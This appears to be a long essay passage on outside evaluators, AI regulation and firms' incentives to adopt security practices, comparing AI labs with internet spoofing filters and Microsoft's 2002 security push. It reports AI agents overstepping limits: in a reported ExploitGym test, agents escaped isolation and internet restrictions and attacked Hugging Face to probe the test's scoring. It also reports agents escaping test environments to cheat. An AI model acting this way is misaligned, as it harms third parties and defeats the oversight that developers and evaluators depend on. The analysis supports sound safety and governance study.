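Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for outside evaluators, and METR's are the most generous. At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started at this tier. A reader therefore needs to know each evaluator's tier, not just that Anthropic has several of them.

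The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should assess it. Anderson's objection to the Common Criteria also applies here, because an evaluator that depends on a company for income has a motive to be lenient.

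METR is in a better position. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71m over six months, and Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to keep working with the company has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

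### OpenAI's narrower programme

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developer's control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

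ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes different tasks for the others. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish its findings. Depending on the task, assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training.

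Apollo's staff have considerable access to OpenAI, but they work under restrictions that few employees face. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. She added that employees matter because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

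OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower in scope than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company can approve many of the individual assessors and set different terms for each group.

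Employees may also hesitate to speak freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Former colleagues told one of the two that they were now afraid to speak.

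Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but judged that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's pledge almost at once and admitted evaluators about two months later, far sooner than Meta produced a framework. But it copied the name more fully than the access, much as some developers had done with frameworks. Besides competition, OpenAI was influenced by the heavy public pressure it faced after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

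OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which partly makes up for the restrictions. If a report lists what the assessors asked for and did not get, readers can decide how much weight to give its conclusions.

A shortage of time and staff can limit an evaluator as much as a lack of permission. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Six people at Anthropic and six from Apollo at OpenAI will also have too much to review, because the companies' agents produce records faster than anybody can read them.

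### The White House accord and the new laws

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. One clause encourages each company to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". This is an advance because it covers companies that never promised to embed outsiders, though Google and Meta had already let METR assess their internal models earlier in the year.

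But a company can honour that clause in many ways. It could hire an accounting firm to read its policies or invite METR to examine its training runs. OpenAI presented its programme as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly fulfils them. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and the company negotiates the contract that determines what an auditor could confirm.

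California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues observe that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic takes in $1m about every eight minutes at the revenue rate it reported for the third quarter of 2026. The law also gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

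Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could confirm that the developer ran the tests in its framework, that the right people approved the release, and that the published results match the internal ones. This would make selective reporting much riskier. But models will have changed a great deal by 2028, and an audit that checks a developer only against its own policy will be no stricter than that policy.

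The European Commission can examine a company that would never invite METR. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask for access to the source code, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission still needs enough skilled evaluators to use those powers well, and rules for models on the European market may not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use.

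### Compliance and safety

Most of these checks are better at confirming that a developer followed a process than that its model is safe. Under its own policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year, which will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic must get a fuller outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also request a fuller review.

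An auditor would find nothing wrong with a developer that ran every test in its framework, recorded the results honestly and obtained every signature. The model could still be dangerous if it recognised half of the tests as tests, or if nobody had thought to test for the capability that later caused harm. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified, so an auditor who used their frameworks as a checklist would miss the same risks the companies missed.

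Compliance is better evidence of safety in aviation than in AI because aviation procedures draw on decades of accident investigations. Airlines and regulators therefore know which checks prevent which failures. AI developers have few such investigations to learn from. An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedure, but nobody has yet established how much protection the procedure gives.

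Process checks are still worth having. They can catch a developer that skips tests or misreports them. They also help with the lemons problem, because a careful developer can use them to prove its claims about its own conduct. Without them, a careless rival can publish an equally impressive framework with almost no effort.

Evaluators learn more about a safeguard by trying to make it fail than by checking that it exists. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found several. An auditor with a checklist could have marked monitoring as present at both companies, but finding out how it could fail took people with inside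 access and permission to attack it.

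## Who bears the harm in address spoofing and in the Hugging Face attack

Monitoring AI agents during tests protects the companies those agents might break into, as well as the developer running the tests. A developer that counts only its own losses will monitor less than those companies would like. Internet providers have faced a similar decision since 2000, when engineers recommended a filter that protects other people's networks and does almost nothing for the provider that installs it. Researchers have tracked the filter's adoption long enough to show how slowly such a practice can spread.

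### Forged sender addresses

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and destination. The sending computer fills in both, so it can give a false sender address, which is called spoofing. An attacker can use spoofing to flood a victim with traffic by sending small requests to ordinary servers with the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send their larger replies to the victim. The forged address also hides the attacker, because the victim sees only the servers' addresses.

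A provider can use source address validation to stop its customers from sending packets with forged addresses. Its routers check the sender's address on each packet leaving the network, and discard the packet if that address doesn't belong there. Engineers recommended this filtering in a document called BCP 38. But *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) explains that the filter does not stop a provider from receiving forged packets or being attacked. The provider spends staff time keeping the filter accurate, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other networks.

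### What the Spoofer project measured

Testing this filter requires sending a packet from inside the network, so since 2005 the Spoofer project has relied on volunteers who run a program that sends packets with forged addresses to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the network did not filter them. In May 2016 the project released a version that repeats its tests automatically. It produced over 414,000 sets of results in the next 39 months, compared with about 23,000 in the previous 11 years.

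In the year to August 2019, 25.2% of the networks tested over IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, let forged packets out from at least some of their addresses. Some of the other networks were protected partly by accident. Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, most home routers share one public address among several devices. They rewrite the sender's address on outgoing packets, which usually makes a forgery useless. Only 6.4% of address blocks behind such routers let forged packets out, compared with 14.9% of blocks without one. IPv6, the newer system, has plenty of addresses and rarely needs address sharing, so this protection disappears as networks move to it.

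In tests without address-sharing routers, 18.3% of blocks and 20.4% of networks failed in 2006, compared with 14.9% and 30.5% in 2019. Luckie and colleagues concluded that filtering had not generally improved. The comparison is rough, because the 2006 figures come from about a thousand tests in one week, after an article on the technology site Slashdot encouraged readers to take part. But a large improvement would probably have shown up anyway. Web encryption, by contrast, went from less than half of Chrome's page loads to nearly all of them in about five years. *Source Address Validation*, a 2023 survey, still describes adoption of the filter as low.

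Partial adoption also gives victims little protection, because an attacker can use a network that doesn't filter. When 14.9% of address blocks are open, an attacker who tries blocks at random needs about seven attempts on average (1/0.149) to find an open one. If half of the open blocks closed, the average would rise to about 13, which would hardly slow a determined attacker. One more provider's filter therefore makes almost no difference to any particular victim, even though universal filtering would end this kind of attack.

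### The filter that protects its owner

Providers can also filter inbound traffic by discarding packets that arrive from outside their network but carry a source address from inside it. This protects their own computers, which often trust internal senders more than external ones. Luckie and colleagues found that inbound filtering is less common than outbound filtering, which suggests that protecting the adopter is not enough to make a practice spread.

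| Networks that failed to filter at least some addresses, year to August 2019 | Outbound (protects others) | Inbound (protects the owner) |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4, without address sharing | 30.5% | 67.0% |
| IPv6 | 32.1% | 74.2% |

This is hard to explain only by who benefits, because a firm has to notice a danger before self-interest can lead it to act. *Source Address Validation* suggests that outbound filtering got more attention because its absence makes the well-known flooding attacks possible, while operators overlooked inbound filtering. Thompson and colleagues found something similar among the last websites without encryption, whose owners had mostly not got round to adding it.

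Once operators noticed, self-interest seems to have helped prompt fixes. The Spoofer project sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed its tests. The emails had no visible effect on outbound filtering, but fixes to inbound filtering fell to about one a month when the emails stopped. The evidence is thin, since the project recorded only 87 inbound fixes, and a later burst of fixes was unrelated to its emails.

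Signing internet routes also benefits the adopter. Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a network can falsely announce a route to another's addresses. Under a system called RPKI, an address holder publishes a signed record of which network may announce its addresses. Other networks can then reject false announcements, which makes the holder's own addresses safer if enough networks check the records.

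RPKI signing is more useful to the network that adopts it than outbound filtering is, so we would expect signing to spread faster. But a gap between their adoption rates would not prove that incentives caused it, because signing is also easier to adopt and to check. Signing takes an entry in a public registry, whereas filtering needs correct settings on many routers and can't be seen from outside. Comparing inbound with outbound filtering is fairer, because both require similar work from the same operators.

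### Lists, pledges and default settings

In April 2018 the Spoofer project began sending monthly public reports to groups of network operators, naming the networks in their region that still allowed spoofing. The number of outbound fixes it detected rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Extra testing may explain some of the increase, but the share of failing networks that fixed something also rose, from 21% to 31% in Brazil and from 16% to 24% in the United States. Brazil was running a training programme for operators at the time, which probably helped.

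Public embarrassment still didn't get most of the problem fixed. Between 2016 and 2019 the project found 352 blocks of IPv4 addresses that operators had fixed and 4,480 with no sign of a fix.

A voluntary pledge achieved even less. By August 2019, 205 organisations had joined MANRS, a routing security initiative promoted by the Internet Society, and 159 of them said they filtered outgoing packets. Among members' networks, 11% failed when the test probably came from the member itself and 25% failed when it probably came from a visitor, compared with 22% of networks in general. MANRS asked applicants for a test result, so a member had good reason to fix the part of its network it would test. An AI developer could similarly behave well where its safety framework can be checked and no better than its rivals elsewhere.

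Most providers can filter without too much difficulty. Comcast and AT&T, which run some of the largest and most complex networks, managed it throughout. Luckie and colleagues identified 438 networks whose provider could have filtered their traffic automatically without blocking legitimate packets. Of these, 21.5% still allowed some spoofing. They argue that the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to switch the filter on by default. Operators would then have to do extra work to expose others to spoofing, rather than to protect them from it.

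### The attack on Hugging Face

AI developers impose a comparable risk on strangers when they test agents that can break into computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure its models' hacking skills. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because refusals make it hard to measure how well a model can hack. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, also took part.

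OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July.

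The agents were trying to pass the test, which included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained them properly. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join. Others noted that it was outside their task but continued with it.

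### Who was on the receiving end

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys to other Hugging Face systems and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face had to clean up after the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible, says that the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models or datasets that users download. But it advised users to replace their own access keys as a precaution, which put some of the work on people who had nothing to do with the test.

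Other developers' safety measures also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The company wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. The attacking agents had worked under reduced safeguards, while the victim faced the full set. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, but the false alarms hindered a company that had no part in the decision to install those safeguards.

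The agents harmed others besides Hugging Face. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch part of the attack. They also stored stolen material in somebody's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's products kept working for its own customers, and it found no effect on their data.

OpenAI was also a victim, since agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Harm to its own systems seems to have influenced its response. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they let it continue. OpenAI intervened on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, and resumed testing two days later. The alert that exposed the attack also came from activity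 inside OpenAI's systems, on 19 July, almost a week after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

So OpenAI twice acted when the agents disrupted or threatened its own computers. The adoption rule would predict this, but a more innocent explanation is that a company's alarms cover only its own network. OpenAI's security staff also did not realise in early July what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the earlier signs as ones the company missed or failed to act on.

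### The costs that came back to OpenAI

The incident harmed OpenAI in several ways. On 25 July, the company stopped all work with the research model and locked its weights away. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and alignment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the work had meant "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Some of the delay would probably have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra because of separate concerns about that model's hacking skills.

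OpenAI also had to investigate. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, rebuilt parts of its research systems and reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour. METR took no payment for its investigation, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that it should never have happened. Customers may worry less than one would expect from the headlines, because the products they use were not involved. But the incident could also affect the trust of recruits and regulators. The pressure that followed was one reason OpenAI let in outside evaluators that autumn.

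It is unclear whether OpenAI compensated Hugging Face. OpenAI's August account describes informing the company and fixing its own systems, but doesn't mention paying for the clean-up. Hugging Face published its disclosure too early for it to show whether OpenAI paid. If OpenAI paid nothing, Hugging Face bore its own costs, regardless of what OpenAI also lost.

### How far self-interest goes

There is a good case that incidents like this bring AI closer to ordinary security. An agent that escapes from a test attacks the developer's own network first, so containing it has a large private benefit, unlike preventing a customer from making a biological weapon. An agent that cheats on a test also ruins the test. And customers don't want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions when a task is difficult.

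OpenAI's response fits this account. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not used them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the attack, but even much weaker monitors would have been better than none.

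OpenAI found in a test that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when it gave them the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The protection was therefore strongest where OpenAI's customers would notice a failure. Tests have to remove some safeguards to measure what a model can do, but that does less to justify the earlier gap in monitoring, because a monitor can observe a model without restricting it.

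OpenAI may even have lost more than everyone else combined, because delaying a leading developer's largest training run is expensive and Hugging Face contained the damage quickly. If so, OpenAI already had enough reason to prevent the attack but underestimated how likely it was. The incident corrected that mistake, and firms in other industries learn to take a danger seriously in the same way.

But the developer's share of the harm falls as the total grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escape costs the developer $500m in delays and repairs. If it costs outsiders $50m, the developer bears 91% of the total. If it costs outsiders $50bn and the developer's losses stay the same, the developer bears about 1%. In practice, lawsuits and lost customers would increase the developer's losses, but only up to the value of the company. Self-interest therefore works best as a safeguard against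 incidents about the size of the Hugging Face attack.

### Warnings before a catastrophe

Learning from incidents also requires the small ones to come first. If limited incidents are *k* times as common as catastrophes, and each event is independent of the others, the chance that *n* limited incidents happen before the first catastrophe is

(k / (k + 1))ⁿ

With nine limited incidents for every catastrophe, there is a 90% chance that the first event is only a warning. If developers need three warnings before they take enough care, the chance of getting all three before a catastrophe is 0.9³, or about 73%. That leaves a 27% chance that a catastrophe happens before the third warning.

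The number of warnings a developer needs matters a great deal here, and OpenAI needed more than one. It had signs of trouble in May, June and early July before it stopped the tests, though these were much less dramatic than the attack itself and may not count as full warnings. The ratio *k* is also unlikely to stay fixed. A more capable agent can do more damage if it escapes, so a larger share of escapes may be catastrophic in future.

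A web shop can defend itself much more easily, because it can learn from break-ins that other shops survived, and next year's attacks will probably resemble this year's. OpenAI, by contrast, warned that future incidents may not resemble the one at Hugging Face. Training a model to stop when a task is impossible should prevent a repeat, but may do nothing about an agent that misbehaves for another reason.

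### What liability and insurance could add

One remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. Luckie and colleagues found obstacles to doing this for spoofing. Victims can rarely prove which network an attack came from, and American law generally does not hold networks responsible for traffic that only passes through them. Victims also have to show economic harm. When the US Federal Trade Commission sued the equipment maker D-Link over poorly secured home devices, a judge ruled that the agency had not shown enough harm to consumers.

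Hugging Face would have a stronger legal claim than a victim of spoofing. It has records of the attack and bills for the repairs, and OpenAI has publicly accepted that its agents were responsible. Because OpenAI was running the agents itself, it would struggle to argue that it was only carrying somebody else's traffic. If the claim depended on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, OpenAI's published account of the early signs would help Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that nobody had seen agents cooperate on such a scale before, though later developers won't be able to make that argument.

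Proof depended on some luck, however. In its disclosure, Hugging Face said it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents four days later, when it found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source itself. A more careful agent could leave fewer traces, and somebody running a downloaded model in private would have no reason to come forward.

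Insurance could make liability influence behavior before any harm occurs, because an insurer has to judge the risk in advance. Luckie and colleagues suggest that insurers might require proof of filtering from the networks they cover. An insurer could also ask an AI developer for its monitoring logs, or charge more for tests that run without a monitor. Incidents like this one give insurers a basis for setting prices, which they still lack for biological weapons. But a developer that pays the same premium however it behaves has less reason to be careful than one with no insurance.

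A requirement also needs someone to check it. The payment card industry's security standard obliges companies that handle card data to filter forged inbound packets, yet most of the networks in the Spoofer data did not do so properly. Many of those networks may not handle card payments, so this is not a direct test of the standard, but it suggests that the rule has had little influence outside the companies it binds. Some firms also gain from leaving the problem alone, since many cloud providers sell protection against the floods that spoofing makes possible. Luckie and colleagues heard that cloud providers had persuaded the US government to drop source address validation from a purchasing standard because it was "too hard to implement".

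### Other developers and the problem of disclosure

Agents at other companies have misbehaved in similar ways. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR's early 2026 review had covered Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. So the behaviour is general, but it is less certain that the developer always suffers the consequences. An escape that stays inside a company's network harms nobody else, and the public may never hear about it.

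That is a problem for the view that incidents teach developers to be careful. Much of the harm to OpenAI came from publicity, which a company can avoid by saying nothing. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered its own part in it, so silence was risky. Still, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its editing and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem. Those exclusions cover much of what another developer would need to know to avoid the same mistakes.

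METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigation. The report appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, where one reader criticised OpenAI's terms and called for a law that would force companies to accept investigators once an incident is serious enough. The investigators would have the sort of access that American transport accident investigators have. Such a law would apply to all developers, so a company that reported an incident honestly would no longer be at a disadvantage to a rival that hoped to hide one.

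## Microsoft's 2002 halt to Windows development

In early 2002, 24 years before OpenAI paused its training, Microsoft responded to a series of attacks by taking about 8,500 engineers off new Windows features for two months to look for security flaws. It put the cost at more than $100m. Changing how a large company writes software was expensive, unlike encryption for small websites, which free certificates made cheap.

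### The worms and the memo

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports this figure and cites an estimate that the whole epidemic cost over $2.6bn. The internet research group CAIDA explains that the worm attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software, on machines without the latest patches. A second worm, Nimda, followed in September.

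Most of that cost fell on Microsoft's customers and others. But the company had to bus engineers to its support centre to help answer calls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* recounts. The advisory firm Gartner then urged businesses hit by both worms to immediately look into replacing IIS. It noted that IIS patches came "almost weekly", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001).

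Customers had complained long before the halt. An analyst quoted in *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing them. Cherry wrote in *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (2001) that the company had apparently seen itself as just a larger target than its competitors, with no greater duty to improve. After Gartner's advice, Windows managers held conference calls with key customers around the world.

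On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees in a memo that security now came before new features, writing that "all those great features won't matter unless customers trust our software". This reversed the attitude Anderson had described a year earlier, that it made commercial sense to ship first and fix later. The Register, which printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), suspected it was a publicity exercise.

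### What 8,500 engineers did for two months

Microsoft had already tried a smaller halt in late 2001, when the team behind .NET, its new programming platform, stopped other work to look for security flaws. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described the larger Windows effort to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 others in ten sessions in a 950-seat room. From 1 February until the end of March, everyone who worked on Windows concentrated on security.

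The engineers began with threat modelling. A team lists what its part of the software must protect and every route by which data or commands can reach that part. It then works out what an attacker could do through each route, how likely that is, and what would prevent it. Gates wrote in *Gates Memo*, a January 2003 email to customers, that engineers found half of the bugs identified during the halt through this analysis.

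The engineers also reviewed the code, and a database recorded which developer had signed off on each file. Testers attacked the product. Outside programmers copy Microsoft's sample code into their own applications, so it received some of the most careful checking even though it never runs as part of Windows.

Microsoft also changed the default settings. It had previously switched on almost any feature that a customer might want, which gave attackers more to attack. Now it switched off several little-used services and gave others fewer privileges. Lipner experienced the inconvenience himself when he couldn't copy his own files to a shared folder, because the new default gave other machines read-only access.

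The work was much less orderly than planned. Lipner later told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, that it was chaotic and that the security team was only one step ahead of the developers. He thought one of their biggest mistakes was trying to turn every developer into a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems to find weaknesses.

Microsoft expected the halt to last 30 days. It lasted nearly twice as long and cost more than $100m, according to *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002). Gates later said it lasted ten weeks, which roughly fits if he included the training in January. He also said the company spent more than $200m on Windows security during 2002.

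The $100m comes to about $5,900 per engineer per month, or $70,000 a year, roughly what an American software engineer earned at the time. It therefore seems to cover little beyond pay, and probably leaves out any sales Microsoft lost by delaying products, which belong under R in the adoption rule. The review delayed the next server version of Windows and a test version of SQL Server, Microsoft's database software, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push*. The teams behind SQL Server, Office and several other products then stopped development for a month or two each.

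### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft couldn't stop all its work every time it wanted safer code, so it turned the exercise into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Senior executives approved it in 2004 in less time than the agenda had allowed, and it took effect on 1 July. It became mandatory for software that handles personal data, is used in organisations or connects to a network.

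*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps. A product team gets a security adviser when it starts planning, and it models threats while designing the software. As programmers write the code, automated tools scan it for known kinds of error, and other tools feed it malformed data to see whether it fails (fuzzing). Once the features are complete, the team holds a shorter version of the 2002 review. Two to six months before the software is finished, a central security team examines it independently of the product team. If the examiners find a pattern of flaws, the product team is supposed to go back to the stage that should have prevented them.

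Lipner and Howard thought other companies could do this without unreasonable cost, and that fewer patches and happier customers would more than outweigh the cost. The staff time is still considerable. Lipner later pointed out that Microsoft had more than 30,000 people in development roles. A rule that takes each of them one hour a week uses as much labour as 750 full-time employees.

### Fewer security bulletins

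Microsoft judged the results by counting its security bulletins, the public notices that accompany patches.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, bulletins in the 15 months before and after a reviewed update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 (email server), bulletins in the 21 months before and after a reviewed update | 7 | 1 |

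These figures come from a 2004 Microsoft post by Michael Howard. Lipner and Howard later compared the two versions of Windows over a full year, and *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives their totals as 62 and 24. The extra 45 days can hardly account for 22 more bulletins on Windows 2000, so the two comparisons must have counted differently. The number of bulletins fell by 78% in the first comparison and 61% in the second.

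Bulletins are also an imperfect measure of flaws. Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list on Windows security, said in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) that Microsoft had included undocumented fixes in its larger updates. In 2003 the company began releasing patches on a regular schedule, which may have led it to combine fixes that would previously have had separate bulletins. It also regraded the Windows 2000 bulletins for the comparison because its old scale had no "important" level, according to Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004).

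In the database and email comparisons, the later period might have had fewer bulletins even without the review, because researchers tend to find a program's easiest flaws first. Microsoft's yearly bulletin totals also varied before the halt could have affected them, falling from 100 in 2000 to 60 in 2001.

The most convincing result is for IIS. Gartner had complained that IIS needed patches almost every week, but in the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, Microsoft issued only one bulletin for the new version, and it concerned a component that was off by default. A change in counting could not plausibly explain a drop that large. Even so, Lipner and Howard said it was premature to claim conclusively that the SDL worked.

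### Slammer and Blaster

The worms continued in January 2003, when Slammer infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes through SQL Server, although a patch had been available for months. That August, Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows, again after Microsoft had released a patch. The same flaw was present in Windows Server 2003, so thousands of engineers had missed it during the two months they spent looking for such errors.

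Both worms also showed that writing better code could not quickly protect existing users. Hundreds of millions of people were still using software that Microsoft had written before 2002, and many did not install patches. A firm that adopts a safer practice gets the full benefit only as its customers replace older products.

### Why Microsoft could afford to stop

In an antitrust case against Microsoft, a US court found in 1999 that Windows had held over 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade. It also found that customers stayed because they wanted the operating system with the most applications, and programmers wrote applications for the operating system with the most customers. A business that left Windows would have had to replace its programs and retrain its staff, and no rival was close to overtaking Microsoft.

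A two-month halt therefore carried little risk for Microsoft in the desktop market. The halt cost $100m, roughly 0.4% of the company's revenue of about $28bn in the year to June 2002. Losing 1% of that revenue to a competitor would have cost $280m a year. Microsoft reported higher sales and earnings on the day Gates announced the cost of the halt.

A Microsoft employee told a security researcher at Purdue University that each major flaw often cost the company close to $1m, according to CERIAS's *What security push?*, though the researcher did not know whether that was true. If it was, having 31 fewer serious bulletins on the new Windows saved Microsoft about $31m in the product's first 320 days. At that rate, savings on handling flaws would have taken almost three years to cover the halt's $100m cost.

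Microsoft's dominance does not explain why it acted, however, because customers who can't easily leave are easy to ignore. That may be why years of complaints had so little effect. Web server customers had alternatives, such as the free program Apache, though the ZDNet commentary *Microsoft IIS miscast as network villain* argued that switching would be "extremely costly". Gates was also betting on .NET and online services, a newer business in which Microsoft still had to win customers' trust. Microsoft stood to gain from better security in markets where it faced competition, while its hold on the desktop meant it lost little by delaying.

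Few firms are in that position. If a frontier AI developer stopped for two months, its customers could switch to a rival's model by changing a few settings, so its losses to competitors could be many times its wage bill.

### How slowly the practice spread

Microsoft wanted others to copy the SDL. By September 2005 it was promoting the process to outside developers, and it published the SDL in 2008, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). It also gave away some of the tools.

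Adobe, whose Reader program was on most PCs, already had a secure development process for new code. But it did not announce a systematic effort to harden Reader's older code until May 2009, seven years after the Windows halt. Adobe could have learned the method from Microsoft years earlier, but it extended the work to its old code only after criminals had repeatedly attacked its customers through flaws in Reader.

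Around the tenth anniversary of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), Matt Thomlinson, the company's vice president of security, said that progress across the industry was "far from universal". In 2022 Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, wrote that every company depended on some software whose makers might not follow a process like the SDL.

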